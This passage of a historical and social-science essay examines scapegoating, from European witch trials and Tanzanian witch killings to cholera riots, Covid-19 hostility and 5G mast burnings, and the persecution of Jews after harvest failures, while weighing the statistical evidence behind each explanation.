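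Leeson and Russ repeated the test with more trial records and added Germany. Colder decades still had more trials, but a fall of one standard deviation in temperature came with only 8 to 16% more, which could easily be chance. They concede that this does not disprove the theory. Temperature records for the period are poor, and comparing places within the same decade misses any cold spell that hit the whole continent, the kind Behringer had in mind.

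Hudson (2016), in *Witch trials discontent in Early Modern Europe*, came to the opposite conclusion. Using data on more than 30,000 trials in 356 regions over 260 years, he found that a one-degree temperature shock nearly quadrupled the number of trials in a given year. The disagreement may come partly from scale, since yearly figures for a small region can pick up one ruined summer, while a ten-year average for a whole country will hide it.

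Bad weather alone was not enough to cause witch trials. The famine of 1315–1317 was among the worst in European history, yet the records that Leeson and Russ collected contain almost no witch trials before about 1400.

The effect of hardship is easier to see in a modern case. In Meatu, a poor farming district in western Tanzania, villagers sometimes kill elderly women as witches, and the killers are often relatives. *Poverty and Witch Killing* (Miguel 2005) used interviews with the councils of 67 villages to count murders and disasters between 1992 and 2002. Witch murders were about twice as common in years of drought or flood as in other years, while other murders did not change. The people killed as witches were 58 on average, 96% were women, and nearly all had relatives in the village.

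Drought or flood cut average village income by about a quarter in 2001, the one year for which Miguel had figures. Epidemics did not reduce income, and witch murders did not rise in epidemic years. This is surprising because 95% of people surveyed in the district said "witches" were usually attacked for causing a death, and only 5% said for causing a drought. Miguel concludes that loss of income drove the killings more than the need for someone to blame. If he is right, the cause of an attack can differ from the accusation, and a family that is short of food may kill an old woman whom it accuses of causing an illness. The killings are still scapegoating, because the women caused neither the hunger nor the illness.

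When Miguel allowed for events that affected the whole district in the same year, such as the El Niño floods of 1998, the estimated increase shrank by a third and was no longer statistically significant. The data contain only 65 witch murders. Because these killings took place outside the law, they are better evidence of why people accuse others of witchcraft than of why a court would take the accusations seriously.

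### Rival churches

Leeson and Russ attribute the European trials to competition between the Catholic and Protestant churches. After Martin Luther broke with Rome in 1517, each side had to win over people who could plausibly join the other. Ordinary people already feared witches and wanted protection, so a church could advertise its power over the Devil by prosecuting them. Where the Catholic Church had no serious rival, as in Spain and Italy, it had less need to advertise, and it could use its inquisitions to crush the few local Protestants.

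No good figures exist for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so the researchers used battles as a measure of religious competition. They found 424 between 1522 and 1654. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people tried for witchcraft, or 3% more when each country was compared only with itself at other times. Battles one or two decades in the future did not predict trials. This fits the idea that religious conflict led to trials better than the idea that some countries simply had more of both.

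German History in Documents and Images' *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)* (2025) maps the same data and points to the overlap between trials and fighting along religious borders. Counted by country, the overlap is much less clear:

| Country | People tried for witchcraft per million inhabitants | Religious battles |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9,796 | 4 |
| Scotland | 5,090 | 32 |
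| Germany | 1,373 | 104 |
| England | 326 | 65 |
| Netherlands | 246 | 54 |
| Spain | 229 | 8 |
| France | 225 | 64 |
| Italy | 50 | 15 |

Switzerland had by far the highest rate of trials and hardly any battles, while England and the Netherlands had many battles and few trials for their size. Battles may be a poor measure of competition, since two churches can compete for converts without fighting, but then the battle counts are weaker evidence for Leeson and Russ's theory that competition between churches drove the trials. The timing raises a similar problem, because the trials peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting from about 1585 to 1615. Leeson and Russ call the lull a religious cold war in which tension was still building, which is possible but hard to test with a count of battles.

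They also conclude that weather, income and the strength of the state were unimportant compared with religious competition. Their own results don't fully support this for income, because less urban countries, which were probably poorer, had more trials. In one calculation, a typical difference in urbanisation mattered about half as much as a typical difference in the number of battles. In another, which adjusted for population, it mattered more.

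### Manuals and neighbours

A magistrate would act on a villager's fear only if he thought witchcraft was a serious crime and knew how to prosecute it. Kramer's book gave him reasons to take witchcraft seriously as a crime and instructions for prosecuting it. Printers issued the book nearly thirty times before 1650, while most books of its kind had only one edition.

Sociologists have studied when 553 cities in Central Europe held their first witch trial. About a quarter held one between 1400 and 1650. The odds of a first trial were about 30% higher when roughly three editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the previous ten years than when only one had. A city was also more likely to start trying witches if places nearby had recently done so, and if it traded with many other cities, especially well-connected ones. Unusual heat, cold or rain in the growing season made no difference, but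 weather may have mattered more in villages, which the data leave out, because city-dwellers could buy grain from elsewhere.

Only five of the nine cities where the book was printed held witch trials, which suggests that printers were not simply meeting an existing demand. The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the book caused the trials. Fourteen editions had appeared by 1520, but the great wave of trials began only around 1560. The book probably made hunts easier to start but did not cause them.

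The evidence for imitation is stronger. At Christmas 1628 the people of Protestant Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed". Both were Catholic, so Leeson and Russ cite the petition as a case of competition between churches, but it is just as good an example of one town copying another. A neighbour's hunt made the danger seem real and showed a hesitant ruler that he could hold trials of his own.

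### Courts with nobody above them

People could demand witch trials, but a judge had to agree to hold them. Johnson and Koyama argue that hunts grew where no higher court kept local judges to the rules. Local judges lived among the frightened people and had good reason to satisfy them, while judges in the capital could safely ignore them and would have to deal with the disorder if a panic spread.

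They put this into a simple model with two regions. Let *q* be the fear of witches in each region, *g* the cost of bending the rules of evidence, and *b* the extent to which a lax court in one region feeds fear in the other. If each court considers only its own region, both bend the rules by the amount

*s* = *q* / (1 + *g* − *b*)

When *q* and *g* are both 1 and fear does not spread (*b* = 0), each court departs from the rules by 0.5. If *b* is 0.5, each departs by about 0.67, because each is now also responding to fear that the other has caused. A central court responsible for both regions bends the rules less, because it takes into account that giving way in one region would cause fear in the other.

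To test the argument, they compared the number of witch trials with tax revenue per head in 21 French regions between 1550 and 1700. They took revenue as a sign of how firmly the Crown controlled a region, since collecting taxes required courts that followed common rules. A rise in revenue of about one standard deviation cut the expected number of trials by more than half, for example from 36 to about 16. Twelve of the regions had witch trials between 1550 and 1609, seven between 1610 and 1649, and only three from 1650 onwards.

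Tax revenue is an indirect measure, and most of the trials took place in five or six regions. When Leeson and Russ ran a similar test on six countries, higher taxes were associated with fewer trials in one version but not in the other. The German evidence fits the argument better. The worst hunts took place in small territories such as Ellwangen, Bamberg and Würzburg, while larger states such as Bavaria and Brandenburg tried fewer people. Among the 553 Central European cities, the odds of a first trial were nearly six times as high in self-governing ones, which answered at most to a distant emperor. But the odds were 82% lower in cities of the Hanseatic League, the northern trading alliance, and many of those also governed themselves. Self-government let local rulers decide whether to hold trials, and some decided against them.

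Scotland had about a fifth of England's population but executed roughly three times as many people for witchcraft. Torture without the government's permission was illegal in both countries, but Scottish local courts often used it anyway, and the government in Edinburgh could not stop them. England's largest hunt took place in East Anglia in the 1640s, when civil war had weakened central control.

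Leeson and Russ point out that judicial torture cannot explain when the trials began, because European courts had used it since the thirteenth century. Torture could still explain why some accusations grew into hunts, since a high confession rate matters only once judges have started asking for accomplices.

### The judges who checked

The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, began to overturn witchcraft convictions while the trials were still increasing elsewhere. In 1588 it banned the water test, in which officials threw a suspect into water and took floating as proof of guilt. It also repeatedly stopped local officers from declaring witchcraft an excepted crime outside its control. Before 1600 it upheld 74 of the 249 death sentences it reviewed, or 30%. Between 1611 and 1640 it upheld fewer than 5%. The timing casts some doubt on tax revenue as the explanation, because the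 Crown's income from its main direct tax rose sharply only after 1635, when the Parlement was already rejecting nearly every death sentence.

Regional courts took longer. In 1670 a young weaver named Bacqué toured up to 30 villages in south-western France with two councillors from the parlement at Pau. The inhabitants filed past him in the square, and he said which of them were witches. He accused 6,210 people, and the councillors began proceedings. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the king's minister, had Bacqué locked up in the Bastille and cancelled the prosecutions. According to the royal order, the procedure was so irregular that it would implicate most of the province's inhabitants.

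Two different legal systems dealt with the same witch panic in the Basque country. In 1609 Lancre went to investigate witchcraft on the French side of the border and had 70 people executed in less than a year, according to Johnson and Koyama. The fear spread into Spanish Navarre, where the Inquisition, a church court under central control, condemned eleven people in 1610, five of whom had already died in prison.

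Alonso de Salazar Frías, one of the three inquisitors in charge, doubted the verdicts. In 1611 he toured the villages, offering pardon to those who confessed. He dealt with some 1,800 people, most of them children, and checked what they told him. He separately questioned people who said they had attended the same sabbath, and their accounts of how they got there and what happened did not agree. He had ointments said to be witches' fed to animals, and the animals came to no harm. Two of his assistants spent a night at a place where witches were said to be meeting and saw nobody. Salazar reported that he had found no proof of a single act of witchcraft, and that there had been no witches in the area until people began to talk and write about them.

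In 1614 the Inquisition's governing council adopted rules based largely on his advice. Inquisitors had to look for natural causes of the alleged harm, and could not arrest anyone merely because another suspect had named them. The second rule would directly slow the spread of accusations. In the earlier example, it would cut the share of named people whom the court arrests from half to nearly zero.

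Spain fits the theory of rival churches poorly. Leeson and Russ count it among the countries that largely escaped the trials, but their table lists 1,949 Spanish defendants, more than in England, and only one death. Other records suggest that the Inquisition allowed about two dozen executions. Spanish courts heard many accusations but seldom executed anyone, apparently because of their procedures.

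The best-known German attack on the trials came from Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest who had heard the confessions of people condemned as witches. His *Cautio Criminalis* ("A Warning on Criminal Justice") appeared anonymously in 1631, shortly after the great hunts in Bamberg and Würzburg. He showed that the courts left the accused no way to prove their innocence. A bad life counted against a woman, but so did a good one, because the judges said that witches always pretend to be virtuous. They took fear at her arrest as a sign of a guilty conscience, and calm as a sign that the Devil was helping her. If she confessed under torture, she was guilty, and if she held out, they concluded that she was using sorcery to bear the pain.

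Spee thought that torture would make almost anyone confess, including the judges and priests. When guilty and innocent people are equally likely to confess under torture, a court cannot use their confessions, or the names they give, to tell who is guilty. Some rulers listened, including Johann Philipp von Schönborn, the bishop of Würzburg, who reportedly stopped the burnings because of Spee. Other territories went on burning people for decades.

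### Salem and the evidence of ghosts

The court at Salem, Massachusetts, relied on a different kind of evidence in 1692. Several girls and young women testified that the spectres of the accused, which nobody else could see, were choking and pinching them. An alibi like the one that cleared Robert Hubert after the Great Fire of London was useless, since a suspect's spectre could attack someone in Salem while her body was at home in bed.

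The chief judge, William Stoughton, believed that the Devil could not take the shape of an innocent person. On that assumption, anyone whose spectre appeared was a witch. The court spared those who confessed, at least for the time being, and hanged those who insisted they were innocent. About fifty people confessed, and many named others. The court used little torture, but its rate of confession was as high as the rate under torture in Germany. By late September it had hanged nineteen people, and one man had died under heavy stones that officials piled on him for refusing to enter a plea.

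In October the minister Increase Mather argued that the Devil could impersonate the innocent, and that it was better for ten suspected witches to escape than for one innocent person to be condemned. Governor William Phips closed the court that month. His motives may have been mixed, since accusers had begun to name prominent people and, reportedly, his own wife. A new court met in January 1693 and gave little or no weight to spectral evidence. It tried about fifty people in the following months. Juries convicted three of them, and Phips reprieved all three.

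The same colony was trying people for the same crime, with some of the same judges. Public opinion had also turned against the trials by then, so the change in the rules may not explain the whole difference. But it removed the evidence that most of the cases depended on.

### Did people stop believing in witches?

Johnson and Koyama find little sign that judges had stopped believing in witches. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone deplored how courts had treated suspected witches, yet he still held that denying the existence of witchcraft contradicted the Bible. Spee and Mather also accepted that witches existed, but they doubted whether a court could tell who was one. This was a narrower change of belief, but it was enough to bring about acquittals.

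Their figures imply that even in a region where tax revenue had stayed the same, there were about three quarters fewer trials in the second half of the seventeenth century than between 1550 and 1609. Something was therefore reducing trials across the whole of France. It could have been growing scepticism among educated people, but the end of the religious wars or better harvests might have had the same effect, and the data cannot separate these causes. Leeson and Russ attribute most of the decline to the Peace of Westphalia, which in 1648 fixed the religion of each German territory and gave the churches less to compete for. They think the scientific revolution may have ended the remaining trials. Neither event can explain why courts in Paris and Spain had become so strict by the 1610s.

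The order of events suggests that legal procedure was the main reason the trials first declined. England executed its last witches in the 1680s, but Parliament did not abolish the crime until 1736. Scepticism among the educated probably mattered more later, by making it unlikely that the trials would start again.

Many villagers never stopped believing in witches. In April 1751 a crowd near Tring, in Hertfordshire, seized Ruth Osborne, an elderly woman they believed was a witch, and dragged her through a pond until she died. This time the court tried the killers and hanged one of the ringleaders, a chimney sweep named Thomas Colley. People who came to watch grumbled that it was harsh to hang a man for ridding them of a wicked old woman who had done so much harm by witchcraft.

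## Epidemics in which doctors, officials and phone masts were blamed, 1830–2020

In the cholera riots of the nineteenth century, the poor accused doctors, mayors and governors of trying to kill them, whereas villagers accused of witchcraft had often been as poor as the neighbours who accused them.

Cholera is a bacterial disease that spreads through water contaminated with human waste. It causes violent diarrhoea and vomiting, turns the skin bluish-grey, and in the nineteenth century killed about half of those who caught it. It crossed Europe in a series of epidemics from 1830. Most doctors blamed bad air until the 1850s, when the London physician John Snow traced the disease to drinking water.

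In *Cholera revolts* (2017), the historian Samuel Cohn compared cholera riots from Asiatic Russia to New York. Rioters told much the same story, that the rich had decided there were too many poor people and that doctors and officials were poisoning them. Cohn found almost no sign that rioters in one country had heard of riots in another.

Cholera killed about 100,000 poor people in Russia in 1830 and 1831. Crowds there sacked wealthy homes, smashed quarantine stations and killed medical staff, according to *Epidemics, pandemics, and social conflict* (Jedwab, Khan and colleagues, 2021). The British Isles had at least 72 riots in fourteen months, though troops killed nobody. People in Glasgow's poorest streets thought the health board was killing the weak, as farmers cull cattle to stop a disease. In Ireland, people said that doctors earned ten guineas a day and £5 for every patient they killed.

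### What the rioters had to complain about

British people had some reason to distrust doctors. In 1828 it emerged that William Burke and William Hare had murdered sixteen people in Edinburgh to supply an anatomy lecturer with bodies. In December 1831 a crowd in Aberdeen burned down the city's new anatomy school, shouting "down with the burking shop". In March 1832 the *Medical Gazette* exposed a trade in the bodies of cholera victims, which dealers moved along the Thames to central London. But Cohn found signs that body snatching was the main fear in only 14 of the 72 riots.

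More often the trouble began when officials took a patient to hospital. The Paris correspondent of an American medical journal wrote in 1832 that people there took the hospital doctors for poisoners "because few patients came out alive". Hospitals, health boards and cholera doctors appeared in a town at the same time as the disease, and patients were already gravely ill when they were admitted. A family who saw a relative taken away and then heard of the death could easily make the mistake of blaming the hospital.

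Burial was another grievance. In Ostuni, in southern Italy, the authorities stopped ordinary people from visiting the sick, viewing the dead or holding traditional funerals. They threw the bodies into ditches outside the town but let leading families bury their dead in church grounds. The townspeople rioted over this in 1837. The same rules were in force in November 1910, when about 3,000 people wrecked the cholera hospital, carried the patients home and burned down the town hall.

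People in Ostuni were right that the authorities treated them worse than the rich, and they were asking for accountability when they demanded a decent funeral. But they scapegoated doctors by attacking them as poisoners.

Berlin's experience suggests that treating people better could prevent violence. In 1831, rumours of poisoning were common throughout Prussia, and people rioted over cholera in Königsberg, Stettin and other towns. Berlin's authorities relaxed quarantine and burial rules, and they and the city's middle classes set up soup kitchens and cared for orphans. The city had no cholera riot then or later. However, this is only one city, and the king had his own reasons to keep his capital quiet.

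### Riots after the cause was known

Many historians have argued that people look for culprits when a disease is new and mysterious. Britain and France fit this view. The cholera epidemic of 1848–1849 killed more people than the first, but Cohn found only four riots in the British Isles, mostly by people trying to keep possible carriers out.

In Russia and Italy the riots became larger and more violent. At Astrakhan, on the Volga, a crowd of at least 10,000 set fire to the hospitals in July 1892 after hearing that doctors were burying patients alive. In Tashkent about 5,000 Sarts, a settled Muslim people of Central Asia, invaded the Russian quarter and beat the deputy governor to death. Cossacks and soldiers then killed 60 or 70 of them. In August, rioters burned down the steel town of Hughesovka, now Donetsk in Ukraine. They had begun by attacking the authorities, stoning police who were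 taking a sick woman to hospital, but they also killed several Jews.

By 1911 scientists had identified the cholera bacterium and knew that water carried it, but this made little difference to people who did not trust them. In August of that year about 1,200 people attacked the town hall of Verbicaro, an isolated mountain town in southern Italy. They caught a clerk who had worked on the recent census, and a woman cut off his head with a pruning knife. The census had come a few months before the cholera, and the townspeople believed that the state had taken it to choose whom to poison.

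The crowds in these riots attacked people with authority over them, so the riots were not a plain case of displacement. But the crowds usually attacked the officials they could reach, such as medical assistants, clerks and mayors, while ministers and kings were relatively safe. At Verbicaro, the crowd shouted both "Long live the king!" and "Death to the Mayor!"

### A survey from Athens to AIDS

Cholera was unusual in causing so much violence. In 2009 the *New York Times* asked Cohn to warn that the name "Mexican swine flu" might lead to hate crimes. He doubted it, and the paper turned down his article, according to the Washington Examiner's *Do plagues make us hate?* He then spent about a decade searching ancient histories, medieval chronicles and newspaper databases for reports of how people behaved in epidemics, and published the results in *Epidemics: Hate and Compassion from the Plague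 of Athens to AIDS* (2018). He found that "few epidemics spurred hatred, social violence, or blame", as he put it in Oxford University Press's *Epidemics and the 'other'*.

The Roman historian Livy mentions 57 epidemics in the quarter of his work that survives. During one in 399 BC, Romans opened their houses to strangers, dropped their lawsuits and unchained prisoners. History Today's *Plague and Prejudice*, also by Cohn, says that such epidemics often eased conflicts between rich and poor. Syphilis acquired insulting names, such as "the French disease", but nobody has found a record of a syphilis riot. During the influenza of 1918, when hostility to Mexicans was growing, well-off women in El Paso, Texas, went into the poorest Mexican neighbourhoods to nurse the sick.

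The survey found a few violent exceptions besides cholera. The massacres of 1348–1351 were the worst, and later outbreaks of plague did not lead to similar ones. From about 1530, courts in France and Italy executed people on charges of spreading plague on purpose. In Milan in 1630, however, most of the accused were local men, including artisans, bankers and aristocrats.

Smallpox in the United States comes closest to the usual picture of an epidemic turning a majority against outsiders. The survey records 72 attacks on patients or the buildings that housed them, most of them between the 1880s and the 1910s. The attackers were often white farmers and businessmen, and the victims were mainly Black people, along with Chinese and other immigrants. In Bessemer, Alabama, white farmers shot patients in an isolation hospital whose patients were nine tenths Black. The farmers called this "the best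 and quickest means of ridding the town of smallpox".

The protesters in India's plague riots of the 1890s were objecting to things that officials had really done, so much of the unrest was a demand for accountability, even where it turned violent. British soldiers and doctors had strip-searched girls for signs of the disease, burned belongings and closed shrines. Hindus and Muslims protested together, and 15,000 dockers and other labourers went on strike in Bombay. India had 63 of the 111 violent incidents that the survey found in that plague pandemic, according to Konstantinidou's (2020) review of the book.

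### Why some epidemics turned violent

In his summary, Cohn puts most weight on lethality, the share of infected people who die, rather than the total number of deaths. He also cites disgust at the symptoms and the speed of death. Cholera and plague rank high on all three. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions, but only about 2.5% of those it infected.

Jedwab and colleagues, whose lead author also led the study of plague deaths and persecution in the Black Death, list six conditions that make conflict more likely:

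- the epidemic is not too deadly;
- its symptoms are distressing;
- it kills young children more than adults;
- people no longer see the disease as supernatural but do not yet fully understand it;
- groups are already hostile to one another;
- the authorities encourage blame or impose harsh controls.

The first condition seems to contradict Cohn, but the two may refer to different measures of mortality. A disease can kill half of those who catch it and still leave most of a town alive, as cholera usually did. Even so, total deaths do not predict cholera riots well. Bilston, in the English Midlands, lost 693 of its 14,500 people in 1832 and had no riot. Sligo, in Ireland, was the worst-hit town in the British Isles and had three.

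Yellow fever is the hardest case for both lists. It could kill up to half of those infected, made them vomit blood, and remained unexplained for most of the nineteenth century. It also killed many of the urban poor, yet caused no large riots in American cities. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that this was because it killed older adults rather than children. They also point out that many Black people in the American South had some immunity, so white families needed them as nurses and servants, which would be another case of complementarity. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the fact, and with about a dozen diseases and six conditions it is easy to find some combination that fits.

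There is better evidence that harsh controls caused the riots, because rioters complained of them and often attacked the people who enforced them. But harsh controls cannot be the whole explanation, because American cities also imposed strict measures against influenza in 1918, and people mostly accepted them.

Bresalier (2020), reviewing the survey in *Samuel K., Jr. Cohn, Epidemics*, accepts that reactions varied widely but finds the book's explanation for the variation unsatisfying. He also objects that it leaves out tuberculosis and malaria without properly explaining why, and that more than two thirds of it deals with the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Tuberculosis and malaria seldom arrive as a sudden shock, so including them would probably make violence look even rarer.

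A more serious problem is that the survey can miss discrimination that falls short of violence. Newspapers and chronicles report riots, but they are less likely to mention a landlord who turns away a tenant. AIDS led to few riots, yet in the 1980s American health officials called it the "4H disease", after heroin users, homosexuals, haemophiliacs and Haitians, and people in those groups suffered discrimination for years. The survey is good evidence that mass violence is a rare response to disease, but much weaker evidence that blame is rare.

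### Covid-19 and hostility to foreigners

Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, and hostility to people of Asian descent followed in many countries. In Italy, people avoided Chinese restaurants, and some parents would not send their children to school with a classmate of Chinese origin. US President Donald Trump repeatedly spoke of the "Chinese virus". *Biopolitics of othering during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ristić and Marinković, 2022) reviews research that links such language to anti-Asian feeling and attacks in the United States.

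*Stigma and Discrimination (SAD) at the Time of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Baldassarre, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) notes precedents for this hostility in the 1900 plague outbreak in San Francisco and the 2003 SARS epidemic. But the targets in 2020 varied by country. VoxEU reported hostility to Africans and white foreigners in China and to Muslims in India, so the origin of the virus cannot fully explain who was targeted.

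The targets also changed over time. *Finding Someone to Blame* describes two surveys in Slovakia. In April 2020, when the country had few cases, the researchers asked about theories that China had created the virus. By November, infections were rising sharply, and stories blaming the Slovak government had mostly replaced those blaming China and the United States.

Comparing places does not easily show how much hostility the pandemic caused. Earlier research found more racial prejudice in American states with more infectious disease, but tolerant people may choose to live in places that cope better with a crisis, and sociable people may both catch more infections and have more foreign friends. Comparing dates is also difficult, because much else about daily life changed in the same weeks.

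*Covid-19 Crisis and Hostility against Foreigners* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) avoided these problems with an experiment. The researchers surveyed 2,186 adults between 30 March and 1 April 2020, during the Czech lockdown. Each participant decided how much money each of a series of strangers should receive. The starting amount was 100 Czech crowns, about $4, and participants could change it to anything from 0 to 200 at no cost to themselves. Since nobody gained when a participant took money away, the researchers counted any amount below 100 as hostile.

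About half of the participants, chosen at random, first answered questions about the pandemic, which typically took 13 minutes. The others answered them afterwards. Any difference between the two groups should therefore come from having the pandemic freshly in mind.

| Recipient | Average amount, pandemic questions later | Average amount, pandemic questions first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the Czech Republic | 133.5 | 132.2 | −1.3 |
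| Someone in the EU | 107.1 | 100.0 | −7.1 |
| Someone in the USA | 78.9 | 73.8 | −5.1 |
| Someone in Asia | 91.4 | 86.9 | −4.5 |
| Someone in Africa | 99.2 | 96.6 | −2.6 |
| A Czech resident from the ethnic majority | 125.6 | 121.4 | −4.2 |
| A Roma resident of the Czech Republic | 76.4 | 73.0 | −3.4 |

On average, foreigners received 94 crowns from participants who had not yet answered the pandemic questions and 89 from those who had. The share of participants who took money from someone in the EU rose from 20% to about 26%, and the share who left that person with nothing rose from 6.2% to 9.3%.

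The effect is small, which is unsurprising because people in the country were already thinking about Covid-19. A bigger problem is that it may not have been specific to foreigners. Participants also gave about 4 crowns less to a member of their own ethnic majority, almost the same drop as for someone in Asia. The drop for foreigners in general was not reliably larger than the drop for an unspecified person in the Czech Republic. Only the result for the EU remained statistically significant after correction for testing 17 kinds of recipient.

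If people had been punishing those they blamed for the virus, one might have expected Asians to lose the most. Participants may have been thinking of Italy, which had one of the worst outbreaks at the time, but the researchers avoided naming countries, so the data cannot confirm this. The experiment also measured hostility without asking about blame, and some participants may have felt less generous after 13 minutes of questions about a crisis.

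### Doctors again, and the phone masts

Covid-19 also revived hostility to medical workers. Protesters in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, destroyed a Covid-19 centre, and rioters in the Netherlands burned testing centres during protests against a curfew. *Attacks on Health Care Workers in Historical Pandemics and COVID-19* (van Stekelenburg, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2022) collects many such cases. Much of the hostility came from fear of infection. In Mexico, for instance, people threw eggs at nurses and kept them off public transport. But in Los Angeles, a train engineer deliberately crashed a locomotive near a hospital ship because he suspected the ship had a secret purpose.

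In spring 2020, people in Britain and several other countries set fire to mobile phone masts. Many of them believed that 5G, the newest generation of mobile network, caused Covid-19 or helped it to spread. Some right-wing extremists believed that governments wanted to use 5G to control the population. Blaming the masts in effect meant accusing the companies and governments that had put them up.

Radio waves cannot create or carry a virus, and Covid-19 also spread in countries that had no 5G. People found it believable that 5G was to blame because phone companies had begun to switch on 5G networks in many countries in 2019, and the new disease appeared at the end of that year. The people of Verbicaro had made the same mistake when they blamed an epidemic on the census that came before it.

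The two also tended to appear in the same places, since companies built 5G first in large cities, where a respiratory disease also spreads easily. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a country has 20 cities, 15 of them with 5G, and 200 small towns, 20 of them with 5G. By April the virus has caused outbreaks in 80% of the cities and 10% of the towns, whether or not they have 5G:

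- Places with 5G: 12 cities and 2 towns have outbreaks, or 14 out of 35 (40%).
- Places without 5G: 4 cities and 18 towns have outbreaks, or 22 out of 185 (12%).

Outbreaks are more than three times as common in places with 5G, although the masts do not cause them. Comparing cities only with cities, and towns only with towns, would make the difference disappear. Someone who compared a map of masts with a map of infections would see only that the two matched.

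## Harvest failures and financial crises: attacks on minorities from 1100 to 2008

An epidemic both frightens people and makes them poorer, so it is hard to tell whether fear or hardship leads to violence. Cold summers and bank collapses mainly make people poorer, so they are a better test of whether hardship alone turns people against minorities. As early as 1940, psychologists looked for such a link by comparing lynchings in the American South with the price of cotton. Records of attacks on Jews in Europe go back much further.

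### Cold summers in medieval Europe

*Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) uses a 26-volume Jewish encyclopaedia to list 1,366 persecutions, 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms, in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. It compares the list with April to September temperatures, which climate scientists have estimated from tree rings, ice cores, pollen and old documents. In most of Europe a cold growing season meant a poor harvest.

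In any five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of persecuting it. If the previous five years had been about a third of a degree Celsius (one standard deviation) colder than usual, the chance rose to about 3–3.5%. Temperatures in later years did not predict persecution, which supports the idea that cold weather contributed to it.

About half of this effect comes from Spain, which expelled all its Jews in 1492, and Portugal, which did so in 1497. Each expulsion was a single royal decision, but it counts once for every city that had a Jewish community. Without them, a cold spell raised the chance of persecution by about half a percentage point. In an analysis that used yearly figures and allowed for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, the effect was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

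Taxes on Jews gave some rulers a reason to protect them, in 1348 and in other years. Contemporaries compared Jewish lenders to sponges that soaked up the people's money until the lord squeezed it out. A bad harvest put this arrangement at risk because it left peasants hungry and the treasury short. A strong ruler could put down a riot and find money elsewhere, but a weak one might give in to the crowd or seize the Jews' property himself first.

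In 1315 the king of France let Jews return on condition that they lent money and served as his fiscal agents, and a run of disastrous harvests began soon afterwards. In 1320 a peasant movement known as the Pastoureaux, or shepherds, attacked royal castles in Normandy and around Paris, then moved south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi, Cahors and other towns. The king protected the Jews where he could, but massacres took place where his authority was weak. This looks partly like displacement, since Jews were easier to attack than the king. But the historian David Nirenberg argues that the shepherds were also deliberately attacking royal taxation, because the king's taxes on Jewish lenders fell indirectly on the Christians who borrowed from them. Some people at the time said that the Jews' debtors had encouraged the shepherds.

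Anderson and colleagues tested the role of weak rulers using an index of how long-established the state was in each region. In regions that scored below average, a cold spell of one standard deviation raised the chance of persecution by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.75 elsewhere. Parliaments and other limits on a ruler's power did not seem to protect Jews.

The effect was also larger on land poorly suited to wheat, where cold does more damage to the crop. This result is less certain, because the difference between good and poor soil could have been chance in the stricter test. The theory did not clearly predict it either, because farmers on poor land may have needed loans more, which would have given rulers there more reason to protect the lenders.

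Three fifths of the persecutions were expulsions, and a ruler could expel Jews to take their property without blaming them for the weather. So the study is better evidence that hardship led to persecution than that people blamed Jews for the hardship.

### Why the link with the weather disappeared

After about 1600, cold weather no longer made persecution more likely. Persecution also became rarer in most of western Europe. The table, calculated from Anderson and colleagues' totals, gives the number of persecutions for every 1,000 years in which a city had a Jewish community. For example, 100 cities that each had a community for ten years would count as 1,000 years.

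| Country | Before 1600 | After 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| England | 15.6 | 0 |
| France | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Switzerland | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Germany | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Austria | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Italy | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Poland | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Spain and Portugal are missing because they had no openly Jewish communities left to persecute. Germany and France still had many, so a lack of communities cannot explain the fall there.

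Better trade in grain may have helped. A growing season one degree colder raised wheat prices by about 25% before 1600, but by only about 6.5% after. Both estimates are much smaller when the researchers account for changes that affected all markets in the same year. They do not think trade can be the whole explanation, because the weather continued to affect prices.

The three researchers put more weight on stronger governments. In France, Cardinal Richelieu protected Portuguese Jews who lived outwardly as Christians, because they were useful as merchants and financiers. Brandenburg admitted Jews in 1671, when its ruler was building up his tax revenue and his army. Johnson and Koyama, two of the three, gave much the same explanation for the end of the French witch trials.

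Milder weather is an unlikely reason, because the late seventeenth century was bitterly cold. Greater tolerance is hard to measure, but woodcuts mocking Jews remained common in Germany until 1800, and Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire expressed anti-Jewish views.

Spain is an obvious difficulty for the argument about strong governments, because its rulers expelled the Jews just after uniting the country and conquering Granada. Strong rulers seem to have protected Jews only when they also wanted them to stay. Anderson and colleagues accept that a government able to protect a minority can also remove it more thoroughly than a mob could, and they cite the Holocaust as the extreme case.

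### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

The Russian Empire confined most of its Jews to the Pale of Settlement, a region that included today's Belarus and Moldova and parts of Ukraine, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Russia. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya, 2020) records 638 pogroms there between 1800 and 1927. Most came in three waves, in 1881–1882, 1903–1906 and 1917–1921.

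Each wave followed a severe crop failure, but other crop failures led to no violence. No wave of pogroms followed the famine of 1891, the largest in the empire's history. The three waves came when there was political turmoil as well as crop failure. In March 1881 revolutionaries assassinated Tsar Alexander II, who had freed the serfs twenty years before, and peasants feared that his successor would bring serfdom back. The second wave came with defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, and the third with the revolutions of 1917 and the civil war.

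The researchers divided the Pale into 576 squares and estimated the chance of a pogrom in each square in each year. The average was 0.5%. In times of turmoil, a local crop failure raised the chance by 2.9 percentage points, and a sharp rise in grain prices across the Pale raised it by 3.8 points. Neither had an effect in calm years.

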